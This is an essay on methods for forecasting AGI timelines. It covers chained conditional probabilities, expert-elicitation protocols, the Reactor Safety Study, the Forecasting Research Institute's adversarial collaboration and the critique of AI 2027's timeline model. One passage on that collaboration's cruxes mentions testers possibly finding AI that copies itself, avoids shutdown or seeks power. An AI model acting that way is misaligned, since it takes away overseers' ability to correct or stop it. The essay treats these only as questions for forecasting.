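A forecaster could write a similar history before estimating the chance of cheap robots. Perhaps a laboratory builds an AI in 2034 that learns office jobs within a week, and by 2037 it costs $15 an hour. She can then ask who is making robots by then, how the AI has helped them, and how many factories they could build in the remaining years. She should write several histories, because a single vivid one could make its ending seem too likely.

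A forecaster can test her conditional probabilities by estimating the steps in a different order, because the chain rule gives the same product in any order. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that some of their steps might make more sense in a different order. They give a 46% chance of enough chips and power, then a 70% chance of avoiding derailment by war. If we ignore the steps in between, these multiply to 32%. Suppose they had instead started with war and given a 75% chance of avoiding derailment, then a 55% chance of enough chips and power if war is avoided. These multiply to 41%. Both products estimate the probability that the same two events both happen, so at least one of the four numbers must be wrong.

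The list of everything that would have to go wrong for AGI to miss the deadline works best if a different person writes it, because someone who has just spent a week on obstacles to AGI is poorly placed to think of them all.

The forecaster should write down a holistic estimate before she multiplies the probabilities. Otherwise she may simply give the product as her forecast, as most of the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report seem to have done.

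Suppose a forecaster's holistic estimate is 10%, but the probabilities she gives her steps multiply to 1%. She should first look for a step she has misjudged or a path she has missed. If she can't find one, she can combine the two estimates, giving more weight to the one she expects to be less wrong. A standard formula averages the logarithms of the estimates, weighting each by one over the square of its typical error, also measured in logarithms. If the holistic estimate is typically off by a factor of three and the product by a factor of ten, the combined estimate is about 6.5%. This assumes the two errors are unrelated, which is doubtful when the same person made both estimates.

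### Asking several people

Risk analysts have formal methods for collecting experts' judgements. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed one that tests the experts first. For each quantity, an expert gives three figures that they believe the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively. The quantities include those the organizers care about and test quantities whose true values only the organizers know.

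With 20 test quantities, a well-calibrated expert should find about two true values outside her outer figures. Someone who finds eight outside gets little or no weight in the final answer. Among the experts who do well on this test, those with narrower ranges get more weight.

For AGI, the test questions could be about chip prices or robot sales, which would favour experts who accurately judge their own uncertainty about chips and robots. The organizers couldn't test whether an expert can estimate the probability of one step assuming several others have succeeded, because they don't know the answers. Researchers also disagree about how much Cooke's weights improve on a simple average.

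The Sheffield method, which O'Hagan helped to develop, relies more on discussion. The experts write down their judgements privately, compare them and argue about the reasons. They then agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) also starts with private answers and a discussion, but each expert then answers again privately, and the organizers average the second answers. Private answers make it harder for one confident person to sway the others before they have made up their minds.

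In a ten-step forecast, the organizers should multiply each person's probabilities together before combining people's answers, because the product of the median answers for each step may not equal the median of people's overall forecasts. Publishing each person's numbers shows whether the same people are optimistic about every step. If they are, the disagreement may be about AI in general, and debating a single step, such as robotics, is unlikely to settle it.

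### What nuclear engineers learned

Nuclear engineers have also calculated small probabilities by multiplying. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. His team started with an event such as a broken cooling pipe and asked whether each safety system would then work, which produced a tree of possible accidents. They multiplied the probabilities along each branch, then added the results for the branches that ended in a core meltdown. The total was about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

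A tree like this can include many routes to the same accident, so it avoids one weakness of a single list of steps. But failures with a common cause still make the calculation difficult. Two pumps that each fail once in 1,000 times will fail together once in a million times if their failures are independent. If one in ten of each pump's failures comes from something that stops both, such as a flood, they will fail together about once in 10,000 times, or 100 times as often.

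In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama started a fire that damaged the cables of several safety systems at once.

In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the study's general method but criticized how the team had carried it out. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and they thought the team had greatly understated how large the errors could be. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979.

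Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misunderstood the problem and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had warned that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. The team proved better at identifying what might go wrong than at estimating how often it would happen.

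An AGI forecast could be useful in the same way, by showing which steps matter most, even if nobody should trust the total. But Rasmussen's team had records of how often pumps and valves fail, while AGI forecasters have no such records for most of their steps.

### Questions that resolve sooner

In its conditional trees project, the Forecasting Research Institute has looked for questions that could tell people something about AI risk well before 2100. Researchers use AI experts' forecasts to build the most informative tree of conditional probabilities they can. They choose questions by how much the answers would change people's minds, so a question doesn't have to be about a necessary step toward the outcome.

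*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a related project at the institute, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants were 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks in 2023 looking for "cruxes", the questions whose answers would change their estimates the most, mostly ones that would resolve by 2030.

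The median worried participant put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25% at the start and 20% at the end. The median sceptic moved from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The two groups stayed far apart even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and each group could summarize the other's arguments well. They agreed that AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But the worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

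One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics who doubted theoretical arguments said a real demonstration would change their minds. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected one of their top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

Even a good question may not bring forecasters' estimates closer together. Suppose Ann gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks testers are 80% likely to find dangerous abilities, and she would change her estimate to 24% if they do and 4% if they don't. Ben gives catastrophe a 1% chance and thinks testers are 20% likely to find such abilities. He would change his estimate to 4% if they do and 0.25% if they don't. If the testers find nothing, the gap between Ann and Ben shrinks from 19 points to less than four.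 If they find dangerous abilities, Ben's estimate quadruples, but the gap grows to 20 points.

Several cruxes together could have a larger effect than one, but Rosenberg and colleagues didn't know how closely theirs were related. If METR finds that AI seeks power, AI is probably also better at writing and deploying other AI systems. Adding the effects of these two cruxes could therefore count the same evidence twice.

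Useful questions about AGI dates should be easier to find, because several of the ten steps have early stages that people can measure. A forecaster could publish probabilities for how many general-purpose robots will sell for less than $50,000 in 2028, or for what an hour of AI work that passes a given test will cost. She should also say in advance how each answer would change her other probabilities. If she said that sales of a million robots would raise one of them from 60% to 80%, readers could later check whether she made that change.

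### Rebuilding the 2023 forecast

The table illustrates how much these requirements matter by applying some of them to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast. It makes three changes, one after another, and is not meant as a new forecast.

| Change | Numbers affected | New total |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.4% |
| Include algorithms and fast learning in the cost estimate | 60% × 40% × 16% becomes 16% | 1.7% |
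| Assume AGI needs 100 times less computing | 16% becomes 36% | 3.7% |
| Allow for cheap AGI needing fewer chips | 46% becomes 80% | 6.4% |

The first change is structural, but how much it raises the total depends on judgement, because merging steps can't change an answer that was already correct. If the 16% is the chance of cheap AGI given that the algorithms and fast learning exist, the merged step has a probability of 60% × 40% × 16% = 3.8%, and the total is still 0.4%.

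The estimate rises to 1.7% only if the 16% already includes the chance that nobody finds suitable algorithms or a way to train them quickly. Christiano's complaint about double counting partly supports this, since the most expensive bins describe algorithms that nobody could afford to use. But the cost calculation gives little information about how long an AI needs to learn a trade, so the overlap is probably only partial, which would put the right figure between 0.4% and 1.7%.

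The second change is a judgement about AI. It moves all ten bins for AGI's computing needs down by two orders of magnitude. With chips ten times better than in 2023, three bins would then cost less than $25 an hour instead of one. The full calculation, with the least improvement in chips first, is

2% × 20% + 50% × 30% + 40% × 40% + 6% × 50% + 2% × 60% = 35.6%.

The low cost of AI agents in 2026 is a reason for some change in this direction, but not for choosing two orders of magnitude in particular. A reader who trusts Cotra's estimate of the brain would move the bins by five orders of magnitude, and one who trusts Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate might not move them at all.

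The reason for the third change is that an AGI that is cheap to run needs little computing, so industry has to make fewer chips for it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders partly allowed for this, assuming that it would take between 300,000 and 30 million wafers to run enough AGIs to do a tenth of the world's work. But three of their seven scenarios need 100 million wafers or more, and only the cost of training could push the number that high. Without those three, the average chance of making enough chips and power is 79%, which the table rounds to 80%. An AGI could still be cheap to run and very expensive to train, so dropping those scenarios requires a judgement about training costs.

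On a logarithmic scale, the first change accounts for about half of the rise from 0.4% to 6.4%. Someone who accepted the new structure and kept every opinion about chips and brains could therefore reach an answer several times higher or no higher at all, depending on what she thinks the original 16% meant.

The rebuilt forecast is still very uncertain. Lowering the log-odds of each of its eight remaining numbers by 1 gives 0.4%, the same as the original forecast, and raising them by 1 gives 30%, well inside the judges' range. The rebuilt forecast also has no separate path for automated research, and its derailment numbers are still based on the assumption that if AGI meets the deadline, it will arrive just before it. Fixing these problems would probably raise the total.

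### Can measured trends replace the guesses?

Some forecasters try to reduce guesswork by extrapolating a measured trend. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, along with the models behind its dates. The timelines model forecasts when we will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), by a blogger and computational physicist, examines that model and its code.

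One of the model's two methods uses METR's measure of the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time. The method starts this length at 15 minutes in 2025 and assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The superhuman coder arrives some time after the length passes a threshold, once the coder has become cheap enough. The method then moves that date earlier to account for AI speeding up research. The forecasters ran this calculation many times with different values for some of the inputs.

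Nikola Jurkovic and Eli Lifland had to choose the threshold by judgement. Jurkovic chose tasks that take a person 1.5 months, and Lifland chose tasks that take ten years. They also had to choose a curve. Each gave about a 40% chance that every doubling would take the same time, and about 40% that each would take 10% less time than the one before.

The table shows how many months AI would take to reach each threshold, before any adjustment for cost or faster research. At 2,000 working hours a year, AI needs about ten doublings to reach Jurkovic's threshold and just over 16 to reach Lifland's. The last row is for comparison and isn't part of the model.

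| Time for each doubling | To 1.5-month tasks | To ten-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Always 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| 10% less each time | 29 months | 37 months |
| 5% less each time | 36 months | 51 months |

All six answers use the same starting point and initial doubling time, so they differ only because of the choice of threshold and curve. The initial doubling time is also uncertain, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, and doubling it would double every number in the table.

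The curve with faster and faster doublings has an odd property. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one takes 10% less time, the total time for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) months.

This never exceeds 45 months, however large n is. The curve therefore reaches infinitely long tasks in less than four years, whatever the starting point. When titotal used the formula to calculate the task length in 2030, the result was an imaginary number. A Reddit user changed the starting length in the model from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, though the median was 2035.

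A curve that eventually breaks can still be a reasonable approximation for a few years, as titotal accepts. But it needs good evidence, and he found the evidence weak. One argument for the curve was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. He pointed out that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

Another argument was that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. He doubted this, especially for language models, which have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. METR had also found faster doublings in 2024 and 2025, but from few data points. The original model treated the 10% figure as certain, although it strongly affects the result.

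*The practical value of flawed models* highlights another of titotal's findings, that the curve the project showed the public didn't match the one in its simulations. It praises his technical work but argues he was too confident in his philosophical conclusions.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project admitted "important limitations and a few outright errors". Correcting the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, using this method and Lifland's inputs. The authors still disagreed with most of titotal's criticisms and denied that the model was bad. They compared their work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can help people prepare even though nobody expects the games to predict a war exactly. They wrote that the alternative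 to modelling was "vibes", and they thought vibes with a model were better than vibes alone.

They have a point, because publishing their method and code let an outsider find the mistakes and let them measure how much each correction mattered. Nobody can do that with a bare guess of 2027. But a model can also make a guess look better supported than it is, and before it was corrected, this one gave a median more than two years earlier than the corrected version. Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to test influential AI forecasts as thoroughly as climate models, by challenging their assumptions and comparing their predictions with what happens. For this model, titotal did much of that work in his spare time.

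According to *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI 2027 project, had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 by the time of titotal's critique. In 2026 the project moved its dates slightly earlier, but by then it was no longer forecasting the original superhuman coder, so comparing the new dates with the old ones doesn't isolate the effect of new evidence.

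METR's data can show how quickly AI has been improving at a set of software tasks, but not whether the trend will speed up or slow down, what length of task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a programmer, or how much AI will accelerate research. The AI Futures Project also uses judgement to adjust its model's results for politics and the economy.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a measured trend too, the 27% yearly improvement in computing per dollar. It helped them estimate what chips would cost but not how much computing AGI would need, and their guess about the computing needed affected their answer much more. A forecast of transformative AGI also has to cover robots, regulation and war. Robot makers can publish prices and sales, but a trend in the length of software tasks won't show whether a government would stop AGI once it was close.
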